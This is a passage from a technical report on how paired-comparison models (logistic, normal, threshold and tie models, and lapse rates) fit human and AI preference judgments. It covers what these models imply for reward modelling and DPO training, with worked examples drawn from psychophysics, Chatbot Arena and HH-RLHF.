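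Counted this way, London beat Paris with 65.7% of the votes, Paris beat Stockholm with 71.9%, and London beat Stockholm with 85.6%. The log-odds of the first two shares are 0.649 and 0.942. They add up to 1.591, so the logistic curve predicts 83.1% for London against Stockholm. The normal deviates are 0.404 and 0.581, and their sum gives 83.8%. The other universities provide three more routes from London to Stockholm:

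| Route | Logistic prediction | Normal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Through Paris | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Through Milan | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Through Barcelona | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Through St. Gallen | 79.2% | 79.6% |
| Observed | 85.6% | 85.6% |

The normal curve's prediction is slightly closer to the observed share on every route, but the sampling error of that share alone is about two points. The choice of route changes the prediction by more than four points, while the choice of curve changes it by less than one. Telling 83.1% from 83.8% would take more than 20,000 judgments of London against Stockholm, even if the other two shares were known exactly.

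How undecided students are counted also matters more than the choice of curve. Dropping them instead of splitting them raises the logistic prediction through Paris from 83.1% to 85.6%, and raises the observed share to 88.0%.

Both curves also fit well when all fifteen pairs are fitted at once. The chi-squared measure of misfit is 5.5 for the normal curve with Cattelan's estimated scores and 6.2 for the best-fitting logistic curve. With ten degrees of freedom, a true model would average about 10 and exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time. The two curves' predictions differ by at most 0.6 percentage points on any pair. The chi-squared values are only rough, because each student judged many pairs and the calculation treats all the judgments as independent, an assumption Cattelan regards as unrealistic.

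Some predictions don't depend on the curve. Cattelan notes that both models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, A's share against C must be at least as large as both of the other shares. The students chose St. Gallen over Barcelona 51.7% of the time and Barcelona over Milan 54.6% of the time, but St. Gallen over Milan only 50.8% of the time. The last share is almost four points too low, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. A large and reliable violation would rule out every increasing curve, including the logistic and the normal.

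### An old question about the shape of the curve

Noether's *Remarks about a paired comparison model* (1960) generalised the model behind Thurstone's law and raised the problem of how the shape of the curve influences the results. *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) is about the same problem. For the six universities, the models are very nearly equivalent.

The logistic and normal curves belong to the same family. In *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, Stern (1990) modelled each comparison as a contest in which two players score points at random moments, each at their own rate, and the first to reach r points wins. The time a player needs to score r points has a gamma distribution with shape parameter r.

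If r is 1, the first point decides the contest. This is the race between two exponential waiting times from the previous section, and it gives the Bradley-Terry model. If r is large, each player's total time is the sum of many random intervals and is therefore approximately normal, so the choice probabilities approach those of Thurstone's model.

The number of points needed to win, r, makes little difference when A beats B in 75% of contests and B beats C in 75%. In a race to three points, a player who wins 75% of contests scores about 64% of the points, at odds of 1.78 to one. The odds of scoring the next point multiply along the chain, so A scores against C at odds of 3.18 to one, or 76% of the points, and wins 90.7% of contests. The corresponding figure is 90.0% for a race to one point and 91.1% in the normal limit. To distinguish r = 3 from r = 1, an experiment would have to measure all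 the shares to within a fraction of a percentage point.

### When both curves fail

Larger datasets can reject a model outright. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test of whether comparisons could have come from a given curve with one score per item. The test fits the scores to half of the data and uses the other half to estimate the squared distance between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones, summed over all pairs. Makur and Singh set the threshold for rejection by simulating many datasets for which the model was true and taking the distance that only 5% of them exceeded.

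They proved that, when every item is compared with every other, the smallest detectable discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of items and k the number of comparisons per pair. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Their simulations put the cut-off for the squared distance at about 0.75n/k. With 21 items and a model whose predictions are typically wrong by one percentage point, the squared distance reaches the cut-off at about 375 comparisons for each pair in each order, or more than 150,000 in total. The typical difference between a well-fitted logistic curve and a well-fitted normal one is less than one percentage point.

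Makur and Singh applied the test to basketball, using games among the 12 teams with the most NBA games since 2002. The logistic and normal models both passed when the data covered few seasons, but the test increasingly rejected both as the period grew longer. They found a similar pattern in votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Both models passed for small groups of chatbots but often failed for larger ones.

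These rejections are weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Teams change over twenty years, so one score per team is wrong whichever curve turns scores into probabilities. The test also kept home and away games separate, and neither model accounts for home advantage. If the data came from a normal curve and nothing else were wrong, the logistic model would eventually fail while the normal one kept passing. Makur and Singh instead saw both models fail together, which suggests that the problem is an assumption the models share.

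### Measured curves and curves without a formula

Psychophysicists also have trouble telling the two curves apart, even though they know the physical difference between their stimuli and can look at the curve directly. In Urban's lifted-weight results for one subject, given earlier, a logistic curve fitted to the shares of "heavier" answers at the seven weights has a chi-squared misfit of 24.2, and a normal curve has one of 27.6. Both values are far above 11.1, the cutoff for a poor fit with five degrees of freedom (seven weights minus two fitted numbers, for the curve's position and steepness).

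Both curves fit worst in the middle, at 96 g, where the subject said "heavier" 51.3% of the time but the logistic curve predicts 41.5% and the normal curve 42.0%. The two predictions are half a point apart, and both are more than nine points too low. The subject's habits may have changed during the experiment, which would make the shares vary more than the chi-squared calculation assumes. Whatever the cause, neither curve describes the data, so a difference of 3.4 in misfit is a poor reason to choose the logistic curve.

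Researchers often judge fit with the log-likelihood ratio, taking its cut-off from a theory that holds for very large samples. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2025), in *Goodness-of-fit Tests for Categorical Models of Psychological Processes*, warn that this theory has limited validity in real data and show that it sometimes fails for psychometric functions. Rare answers need particular care. At 84 g the normal curve predicts only four "heavier" answers in 300, so a few stray answers can change the test result.

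Some psychophysicists avoid the choice by not assuming a formula. Żychaluk and Foster, in *Model-free estimation of a psychometric function*, point out that a standard curve works well if it is correct, but researchers rarely know which curve is correct, and a wrong one can mislead them. They propose local linear fitting, which assumes only that the true curve is smooth. To estimate the curve at 95 g, for instance, the method fits a straight line mainly to the results from nearby weights and takes the height of that line at 95 g. Repeating this at every weight traces out the whole curve. The researcher still has to decide how wide a range of weights counts as nearby. Too wide a range flattens real bends in the curve, and too narrow a range makes the estimate follow the noise.

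For Urban's subject, the fitted logistic and normal curves both reach 50% "heavier" at 97.2 g, but a straight line between the observed shares at 92 and 96 g reaches it at 95.9 g. The two fitted curves have nearly the same shape, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is secure.

An even simpler method is enough when only the threshold matters. In *Threshold estimation in two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) tasks*, Ulrich and Miller adapted the Spearman–Kärber method, which needs no assumption about the shape of the curve and little more than a pocket calculator. It treats each rise in accuracy between two neighbouring stimuli as the share of thresholds that lie between them, then takes the average threshold.

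Suppose observers are right 50%, 64%, 82%, 95% and 100% of the time when two weights differ by 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 g. Rescaling these scores so that guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1 gives 0, 0.28, 0.64, 0.90 and 1. The rises between successive scores are 0.28, 0.36, 0.26 and 0.10, and the midpoints of the intervals are 2, 6, 10 and 14 g. Multiplying each rise by its midpoint and adding the results gives an average of 6.7 g. This average need not equal the JND, which is 6.4 g here if we draw a straight line between the results at 4 and 8 g.

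Both methods need a physical horizontal axis, which chatbot responses lack. A researcher could estimate the responses' latent scores and a flexible curve together, choosing the curve that makes the gaps between scores add up best along all the chains. But additivity would then have to determine both the curve and the scores, and it constrains the curve only weakly when two quite different formulas predict 90% and 91% for the same chain.

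### Do heavier tails fit better?

A common argument for the logistic curve is that people make more surprising choices than the normal curve predicts. Data from Urban's subject give this some support. At 84 g the subject said "heavier" 2.7% of the time, while the logistic curve predicts 2.1% and the normal curve 1.4%. At 108 g the subject failed to say "heavier" 5.7% of the time, while the logistic curve predicts 4.1% and the normal curve 3.7%. The logistic curve is closer at both ends, although it still predicts too few errors. But these data come from only one subject, and both curves fit badly in the middle.

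The university survey, by contrast, very slightly favours the normal curve. London beat Stockholm more often than either curve predicted, but the normal curve came closer. However, the most one-sided pair in that survey had a share of only 86%, where the tails hardly matter. The basketball and chatbot results don't favour either curve, since both models passed and failed the same tests. None of this is good evidence that logistic tails are correct.

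Good evidence would require chains of items whose ends are very unequal, with thousands of judgments on each link. Even then, a normal curve that allows for occasional lapses of attention could fit people's choices as well as a logistic curve without them, because lapses could explain the extra errors on comparisons between the most unequal items.

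## What do annotators do when two responses are nearly equal?

Many of the pairs that annotators judge are very close. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. A user wants help setting up a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models trained on the dataset scored the two answers 0.003 apart on average, but the annotator still had to choose one.

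There are two accounts of how annotators choose between nearly equal responses. In the smooth account, even a tiny gap in quality makes them slightly more likely to choose the better response. The logistic and normal curves both work this way, and both are steepest at a gap of zero. On the logistic curve, taking the majority of about 270 votes would identify the better response 95% of the time at a gap of 0.2, while a gap of 0.02 would require about 27,000 votes. In the threshold account, a gap below some limit has no effect on annotators, so they pick at random. The curve is flat around zero, and no number of votes would reveal the better response.

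Duncan Luce developed a model with a threshold in 1956 and the choice axiom, which gives the logistic curve, in 1959. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) combines the two in a more general model.

### Luce's cups of coffee

Economists generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, rejected this assumption because people cannot discriminate perfectly. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is offered 401 cups. The first contains one cube and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more, so the last contains five. The person is indifferent between any two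 neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

Luce's model gives each item a score u and adds a fixed threshold δ. The person prefers A to B exactly when

u(A) > u(B) + δ

and otherwise notices no difference in value. Preference is still transitive under this rule, but indifference is not. Luce called the resulting pattern a semiorder. Apart from the requirement that nothing is preferred to itself, two conditions define it:

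- If the person prefers A to B and C to D, then the person also prefers A to D or C to B.
- If the person prefers A to B and B to C, then any other item D is either worse than A or better than C. (A and C are more than 2δ apart, so D can't be within δ of both.)

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that if preferences over a finite set of items meet these conditions, scores and a threshold can represent them.

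Luce's δ differs from the JND defined earlier, which is a point on a smooth curve. A semiorder has no noise, so a person always gives the same answer about the same pair. Under this threshold account, if annotators compared only neighbouring cups, every label would be a tie, and a reward model that treated ties as evidence of equal quality would give all 401 cups the same reward. The remedy is to compare cups that are further apart. Under the smooth account, a very large number of forced choices between neighbours would also work.

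*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) turns Luce's rule into a likelihood for learning from preferences. Each stated preference requires the preferred item's score to exceed the other's by more than δ, and each report of no noticeable difference requires the two scores to differ by at most δ. A set of scores has a likelihood of 1 if it meets all these requirements and 0 otherwise. Only the ratio of each score difference to δ matters, so δ becomes the unit of the scale. Where the data don't determine the scores, the model relies on a prior assumption that similar items have similar scores.

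In a test of the method, an imaginary person, Alice, compares room temperatures. After 17 preferences and two reports of no difference, the results did not settle whether Alice could discern a difference in value between 13 °C and 18 °C. After 40 comparisons, they indicated that she probably could not.

This likelihood doesn't allow for mistakes, so if Alice prefers 20 °C to 18 °C today and 18 °C to 20 °C tomorrow, it is zero for every possible set of scores. For cases where Alice must choose even between items she can't tell apart, Benavoli and Azzimonti replace the threshold with a normal curve, whose noise plays a similar role to δ.

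### Do guesses beat chance?

If differences that people cannot report had no effect on them, their forced guesses would be right half the time. In 1884 Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow compared slightly different pressures on a finger and rated their confidence in each answer. Even when they had no confidence, they were right about three times in five. Cattell and Fullerton's observers, described earlier, showed the same pattern. So for simple sensations, differences well below the size people can report still influence their judgments.

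These experiments could still have missed a lower threshold. Suppose gaps below 0.05 have no effect. The logistic curve predicts 51.2% correct at a gap of 0.05, and an experiment would need about 12,500 judgments to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from 50%. A threshold that small is very hard to rule out, but it would make little difference to a reward model.

Noise makes the two accounts harder to separate. If the threshold applies to the perceived difference, which varies from one occasion to the next, even a small gap will sometimes look large enough to notice, more often in the right direction than the wrong one. The choice curve then rises through zero even if the judge guesses whenever they notice no difference. With logistic noise, and a judge who would notice no difference in half of all equal pairs, the slope at zero is 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the standard logistic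 curve. The curve is shallower at zero than on either side only if the judge would notice no difference in more than about 58% of equal pairs. It has a completely flat stretch only if there is a threshold and no noise.

### Three models of ties

Many annotation forms let annotators mark two responses as tied. Statisticians have proposed three main ways to model ties, each with one extra parameter. In the formulas below, g is response A's latent score minus response B's.

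W. A. Glenn and H. A. David added a threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960. The judge calls a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than t, so

P(A wins) = Φ(g − t)

P(B wins) = Φ(−g − t)

and the remaining votes are ties. Here the unit is the standard deviation of the perceived difference. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, mention this model as the normal counterpart of the logistic ones.

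P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper did the same for the Bradley-Terry model in 1967:

P(A wins) = σ(g − t)

P(B wins) = σ(−g − t)

As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Rao and Kupper thought that some judges cannot perceive small differences and call a tie when the difference falls below a sensory threshold.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold. Davidson wanted to keep Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of A winning rather than B depend only on their strengths. Davidson also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Together these requirements give each outcome a weight:

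A wins: e^(g/2)

B wins: e^(−g/2)

Tie: ν

The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The parameter ν represents the general tendency to call ties.

To compare the models, suppose that annotators declare a tie on half of all equal pairs, as Chen and colleagues assume in their experiments. Then t is 0.67 for Glenn and David and 1.10 for Rao and Kupper, and ν is 2. Now suppose that A is one JND better than B, so that A would win 75% of the votes if ties were not allowed. The gap between A and B is then 0.67 on Glenn and David's scale and 1.10 on the other two.

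| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn and David | 50.0% | 41.1% | 8.9% | 84.9% |
| Rao and Kupper | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 83.3% |
| Davidson | 40.2% | 46.4% | 13.4% | 75.0% |

In Davidson's model, the ratio of A's weight to B's is e^g for any value of the tie parameter ν, so the log-odds that A wins a decisive vote equal the gap g, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Allowing ties reduces both responses' shares of the vote by the same proportion.

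In Rao and Kupper's model, ties remove a larger share of the worse response's votes. For example, if 100 votes would split 75 for A and 25 for B without a tie option, a threshold that turns a third of A's votes (25) into ties also turns three fifths of B's (15) into ties. Perceived differences in the wrong direction are usually small, so most of them fall below the threshold. The remaining votes favour A by five to one instead of three to one, which gives log-odds of 1.61 when the gap between the responses is 1.10.

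The two models also interpret ties differently. In Rao and Kupper's model, 25 of the 40 tied votes lean towards A. If the judges had to choose and followed their leanings, 62.5% of those choices would be right, which is similar to Peirce and Jastrow's result. Davidson's model treats a tie as a third outcome and doesn't specify what the judge perceived.

Neither model fits well with a single tie parameter. Ameli and colleagues applied both to votes from Chatbot Arena and found errors of more than 10% on ties. The errors fell by two orders of magnitude when they let the tie parameter depend on which two chatbots were competing, so a pair's tie rate evidently depends on more than the gap between them.

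### Ties and the criterion

Signal detection theory suggests that a tie depends on where annotators set their criterion as well as on how well they can tell the responses apart. Suppose annotators are told to call a tie only when they can't decide, and this halves Rao and Kupper's threshold from 1.10 to 0.55. At a gap of 1.10, ties fall from 40% to 20%, while A's wins rise to 63% and B's to 16%. The annotators are no more sensitive than before, and would still pick A 75% of the time if they had to choose. Nor does a high tie rate show that annotators can't tell the responses apart, because they may have been told that ties are fine.

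Changing the instructions would also be a good way to test the models against each other. In Rao and Kupper's model, the stricter criterion for ties lowers A's share of the decisive votes from 83% to 80%. In Davidson's model, it lowers the tie parameter ν but leaves A's share at 75%.

AI judges also differ in how readily they call ties. Liu and colleagues used the same prompt to ask two language models whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen2 had a less strict criterion for a tie. Qwen2 may also have been worse at telling the responses apart, and it isn't possible to separate these explanations from the counts alone.

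Some models separate whether a difference is reported from its direction. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) ask a language model, acting as a judge, how two items such as cover letters differ. Each feature has its own baseline chance of being mentioned, which rises with the gap between the items on that feature. If the judge mentions the feature, a logistic curve gives the probability that it names the stronger item, with an allowance for position bias. Decisive answers are also logistic in Davidson's model. If the judge doesn't mention the feature, the method counts this as evidence that the gap is small, after allowing for how rarely the judge mentions that feature in general.

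### Hearing a difference and preferring one side

People can also notice a difference and not care about it. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) compared people's ability to hear differences with their preferences, using four AI systems that remove noise from speech recordings and 92 volunteers recruited online. In one task, listeners heard three clips of the same four-second recording, two of them identical, and had to pick the odd one out. In the other, they heard two clips and said which they would prefer for everyday listening, or that they had no preference.

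Listeners picked the correct clip in 1,775 of 2,541 odd-one-out trials (70%) and stated a preference in 68% of trials. A third of blind guesses would be correct, so if listeners either heard the difference or guessed blindly, they heard it in only about 55% of trials, less often than they stated a preference.

This doesn't prove that people stated preferences between clips they could not tell apart, because finding the odd clip among three is harder than comparing two. The correction for guessing also depends on the threshold account, in which every guess is blind. In the smooth account, some of the answers counted as lucky guesses would reflect a faint impression of the difference.

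The results for individual systems show more clearly that detecting a difference is separate from preferring one side. Listeners distinguished every system's output from the clean recordings at above-chance rates, but on average they liked the output of one system, MambAttention, as much as the clean recordings. A Bradley-Terry model would give these two about the same latent score, although listeners can tell them apart. The comparisons between systems are only approximate, because each pair of systems was tested on different recordings and listeners used their own equipment.

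Annotators can nearly always tell two chatbot responses apart, because the responses contain different words. An annotator who calls a tie usually means that neither response is better, so the relevant threshold is for judging a difference in value, not for perceiving a difference between the texts.

### Dropping, splitting or forcing ties

A standard Bradley-Terry reward model does not allow for ties, so developers drop them, count them as half a vote for each response, or prevent them by requiring annotators to choose. Each option affects the rewards differently, and the effect depends on how the ties arose.

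Let T be the share of equal pairs that annotators would call a tie. For small gaps, the Bradley-Terry model then multiplies the true gap by these factors:

| Treatment of ties | If Rao and Kupper are right | If Davidson is right |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1 + T | 1 |
| Split them evenly, or force choices that are blind guesses | 1 − T² | 1 − T |
| Force choices that follow the judge's leaning | 1 | Not specified |

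*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, and 21.1% among the closely matched ones. The second figure is a rough estimate of T. With T at 0.21, if Rao and Kupper are right, dropping ties makes small gaps look 21% too large, while splitting them makes small gaps look 4% too small. If Davidson is right, dropping ties doesn't distort small gaps, but splitting them makes small gaps look 21% too small. These figures are only illustrative, because two chatbots that are equally good overall can still give unequal answers to a particular prompt.

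The distortion would matter less if it changed every gap by the same factor, since that would only change the unit. It does not. Liu and colleagues derived the effect of forcing blind guesses when Rao and Kupper's model is true. Writing θ for e^t, they proved that the inferred gap is

g + ln((2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−g)))

The second term always pulls the gap towards zero, by at most ln((1 + θ²) / 2θ). If annotators call half of all equal pairs ties, θ is 3 and this limit is 0.51. A true gap of 1.10 then shrinks to 0.85, a loss of 23%, while a gap of 4 shrinks to 3.51, a loss of 12%. Training therefore understates small improvements by a larger proportion than large ones. This result assumes that forced choices are blind guesses, which the early experiments on sensation contradict. If annotators follow their leanings instead, forcing a choice recovers the true gap.

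Another drawback of forcing annotators to choose is that a choice between two nearly equal responses looks the same as a confident one, so anyone who collects only one label per pair can't tell which pairs were close.

### Training with ties

Several teams have used tie models in training, mostly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO defines a response's reward as a constant β times the log of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began. It adjusts the language model so that these rewards fit the annotators' choices. Developers often train only on clear preferences. Chen and colleagues note that Meta discarded pairs of similar responses when it trained Llama 3.

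Chen and colleagues tested whether the discarded pairs could be useful. For translation, they had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie. For summarisation, they trained a model with ordinary DPO and treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie.

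Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, labelled as wins for the slightly better response, made the translations and summaries worse. When the same pairs were added using Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's model instead, the trained models performed about as well as those trained only on clear pairs, and drifted less from their starting point.

The rewards changed a lot as well. On new translation pairs, with β at 0.1, training only on clear pairs gave tied translations an average reward gap of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2. A gap of 13 implies near certainty about which translation is better, so the model was wildly overconfident about pairs that were nearly equal. Training with ties under Rao and Kupper's model cut the standard deviation to 1.3. It also made ties easier to recognise:

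| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Ties recognised |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao and Kupper on clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The improvement comes from how each loss handles a tie. With the settings used here and a current reward gap of 1.10, the slope of the loss, which pulls the two rewards together, is 0.40 for Rao and Kupper, 0.25 when a tie counts as two half votes, and 0.13 for Davidson. Ordinary DPO pushes the rewards of a tied pair apart, as it does for any other pair.

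These experiments show that a model needs some examples of close pairs to learn that gaps can be small. They are not evidence about ties in human judgments, because the tied pairs were selected using an automatic score.

Liu and colleagues also used Rao and Kupper's model. They first corrected for the shrinkage that ties would cause in HH-RLHF, where annotators had to pick one response. On a language model with 160 million parameters, the correction raised accuracy on held-out choices from 53.3% to 60.4%. With the correction, a model with 2.8 billion parameters produced responses that AI judges preferred to those from ordinary DPO in 56% or 54% of decisive comparisons, depending on the judge.

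The gain in accuracy is hard to attribute to better estimates of the reward gaps. The correction changes the size of each gap but never its sign, so a flexible model with enough data would predict the same winners with or without it. The small model trained for only one pass through the data, and its baseline was barely above chance, so the correction may have helped it learn faster. In a simulation where the true rewards were known, modelling ties reduced the average error in the gaps by only 0.02 to 0.04.

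They also trained on ties labelled by Llama 3 and Qwen2. The advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties in the training data, but was smaller with the labels from Qwen2, which labelled ties more freely. *TODO* (2024), which adds a third label for ties to DPO, also consistently outperformed ordinary DPO. For video, *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the standard Bradley-Terry loss often produces sizeable reward gaps between tied responses, while a loss based on Rao and Kupper's model keeps the gaps close to zero.

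Counting a tie as half a vote for each option can be enough when the tie is informative. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) teach robots which features of a situation matter to a person. They might show the person two positions of a robot arm near a stove and ask which better respects the need to keep its distance. If the stove is off, the person can answer that the two are equivalent. The method enters this answer as 0.5 in a Bradley-Terry loss and gives such answers their own weight. Dropping them would discard the evidence that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off.

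In other settings, the treatment of ties hardly matters. *RENEW* (2026) trains models to predict what will happen in simple puzzle games, using a program to judge which of two predictions is closer to the truth. It found only small and inconsistent differences between dropping ties and labelling them 0.5. In Sokoban, including ties reduced the average prediction error from 0.115 to 0.086 for a simple baseline but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 for RENEW's own method, and both changes were within the range of uncertainty. The program called a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error, so there was no threshold or criterion for a tie model to capture.

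## What happens when one response is clearly better?

An annotator who compares a correct answer with gibberish can easily see which is better, but may still click the wrong button, mix up the two columns or not bother to read. Psychophysicists call such errors lapses. They happen at roughly the same rate however large the gap between the responses is, so they matter most on obvious pairs, where the logistic curve predicts almost no errors. Even a lapse rate of 2% makes a true gap of 6 look like a gap of 4.4.

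### A curve that stops short of 100%

Psychophysicists often describe a measured curve with four numbers. Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function*, write the chance of a correct answer at stimulus strength x as

P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ − m) F(x)

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the logistic or the cumulative normal. Two of the four numbers set its position and steepness. The guess rate γ is the accuracy when the stimulus is too weak to perceive, which is 50% in a forced choice between two items. The miss rate m is the share of wrong answers when the stimulus is as strong as possible. Treutwein and Strasburger attribute these misses to faulty equipment or lapses of attention.

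Many psychophysicists call m the lapse rate, but in this report the lapse rate λ is the share of judgments that people make without regard to the items. If people guess between two items when they lapse, half of the guesses are wrong, so λ is twice m.

For preferences, suppose an annotator picks at random in a share λ of comparisons and otherwise follows the link function. With g for A's latent score minus B's,

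P(A over B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) σ(g)

The probability now runs from λ/2 to 1 − λ/2 instead of from 0 to 1. With a lapse rate of 10%, it never exceeds 95%:

| True gap | Share without lapses | Share with 10% lapses | Gap that a plain logistic model infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.4% | 2.65 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 94.8% | 2.90 |

The inferred gap can never exceed 2.94, the log-odds of 95%. Raising the true gap from 4 to 6 adds only 0.25 to it.

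Log-odds therefore no longer add up. Suppose A is 2 better than B, and B is 2 better than C. Each of those comparisons has log-odds of 1.68, so a plain logistic model predicts log-odds of 3.36 for A against C, which means A would win 96.6% of votes. The actual share is 93.4%. Adding normal deviates gives 97.8%, which is further off. With about 500 votes on each of the three pairs, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting that log-odds don't add. At a lapse rate of 2%, the same test would need about 5,000 votes on each pair. Telling the logistic curve from the normal one on a similar chain took about 1,900.

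Urban's data on lifted weights may show lapses. The subject described earlier called the second weight heavier in 7 of 300 trials at 88 g and in 8 of 300 at 84 g, so making the weight another 4 g lighter did not reduce the errors. A lapse rate of about 5% would explain this, though the counts are very small.

Lapses can also make normal noise look logistic. With a lapse rate of 2.4%, the normal curve predicts 1.8% errors at a gap of 4, the same as the logistic curve without lapses. At a gap of 2, the normal curve with lapses predicts 11.5% and the logistic curve 11.9%. The two models differ clearly only on very unequal pairs, such as those with a gap of 6, where the normal curve with lapses predicts 1.2% errors and the logistic curve 0.25%. Even if the error rate levelled off at such gaps, that would not prove that annotators lapse, because pooling people with different tastes can flatten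 the curve in the same way.

### One blink in 300 trials

Wichmann and Hill (2001) give an example of how much a single lapse can distort a fitted curve. An imaginary observer does a forced-choice detection task with six stimulus strengths and 50 trials at each. At the highest strength, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the last one, has to guess and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve has to end at 100% correct, this one error lowers its slope from 1.045 to 0.560.

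Under the curve fitted before the blink, the chance of an error at that strength was about 3 in a million billion. With the miss rate fixed, the fit can make such an error more likely only by flattening the whole curve. When Wichmann and Hill let the miss rate vary, the slope barely changed, at 1.062.

They then simulated 672,000 experiments with lapse rates from 0 to 5%, between 120 and 960 trials, and seven ways of spacing the stimuli. Ignoring lapses made slopes up to 30% too shallow and shifted thresholds by up to about 8% of the stimulus range. The bias was worst when some of the stimuli were easy. More trials reduced the random scatter but not the bias, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% confidence interval.

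Wichmann and Hill's remedy is to estimate the miss rate along with the threshold and slope, but to keep it between 0 and 6%. This removed nearly all the bias when there were at least 480 trials. The estimates of the miss rate were poor, because lapses are rare and only show up on easy stimuli, but they were good enough to protect the estimates of threshold and slope. Wichmann and Hill suggest encouraging, or possibly replacing, an observer whose true miss rate is above 6%.

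Fixing the miss rate at a small constant worked less well, because the estimates were reliable only if the constant was within about one percentage point of the true rate. In Wichmann's own experiments, the fitted rate ranged from 0 to 5% even for a single observer.

### How strongly one wrong label pulls

The same problem arises in reward modelling. Suppose a model scores A above B by a large gap g, and an annotator picks B by mistake. If P(g) is the model's probability for A, the loss on this label is −log(1 − P(g)). The slope of the loss gives the strength with which training pulls the two scores together:

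pull = P′(g) / (1 − P(g))

where P′ is the slope of the choice curve. For the logistic curve, P′ is σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), so the pull is simply σ(g). It levels off at 1.

For a normal curve Φ(cg), the pull is cφ(cg) / (1 − Φ(cg)), where φ is the height of the normal bell curve. When x is large, the area under the bell curve beyond x is close to φ(x)/x, so for large gaps the pull is close to c²g and grows without limit. Setting c to 0.627 matches the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and the pull then grows by about 0.39 for each unit of gap.

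With lapses, the pull is

(1 − λ) σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) / (λ/2 + (1 − λ)(1 − σ(g)))

As the gap grows, the numerator of this fraction approaches zero but the denominator never falls below λ/2, so the pull also approaches zero. The same would happen with a normal curve with lapses.

| Gap before the wrong label | Logistic | Normal | Logistic with 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.77 | 0.24 |
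| 6 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.04 |

Correct labels on the same pair pull the scores apart, but only weakly once the gap is large. At a gap of 6, balancing one wrong label takes about 400 correct labels under the logistic curve and nearly 12,000 under the normal curve. With a 10% lapse rate, it takes 18.

In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) proved that the influence of a flipped pair under ordinary DPO is bounded but never fades to zero. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each label's influence by a power of the probability that the model assigns to that label, so labels with very low probability have almost no effect. They used it to find likely mistakes in HH-RLHF, and removing those labels improved the results of several training methods.

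The lapse formula, which Christiano and colleagues were already using in 2017, also has this fading property. Fujisawa and colleagues state that no existing alignment method had it, but their proof covers only DPO and four of its variants.

A drawback of fading influence is that a correct label has little effect when the model is confidently wrong about a pair, because the model treats the label as a likely lapse. If the model scores the worse response 6 higher, each label for the better response has a pull of only 0.04. Labels on other pairs would have to correct the mistake.

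### Losses designed for noisy labels

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that humans have a constant chance of error, which doesn't shrink to zero when the difference in reward is extreme. The 10% figure was itself an assumption, and setting it too high also distorts the estimated gaps. If annotators never lapse, a true gap of 2 means they choose the better response 88.1% of the time, but fitting a model with 10% lapses to that share gives a gap of 2.48. Under that model, no finite gap can account for a share above 95%.

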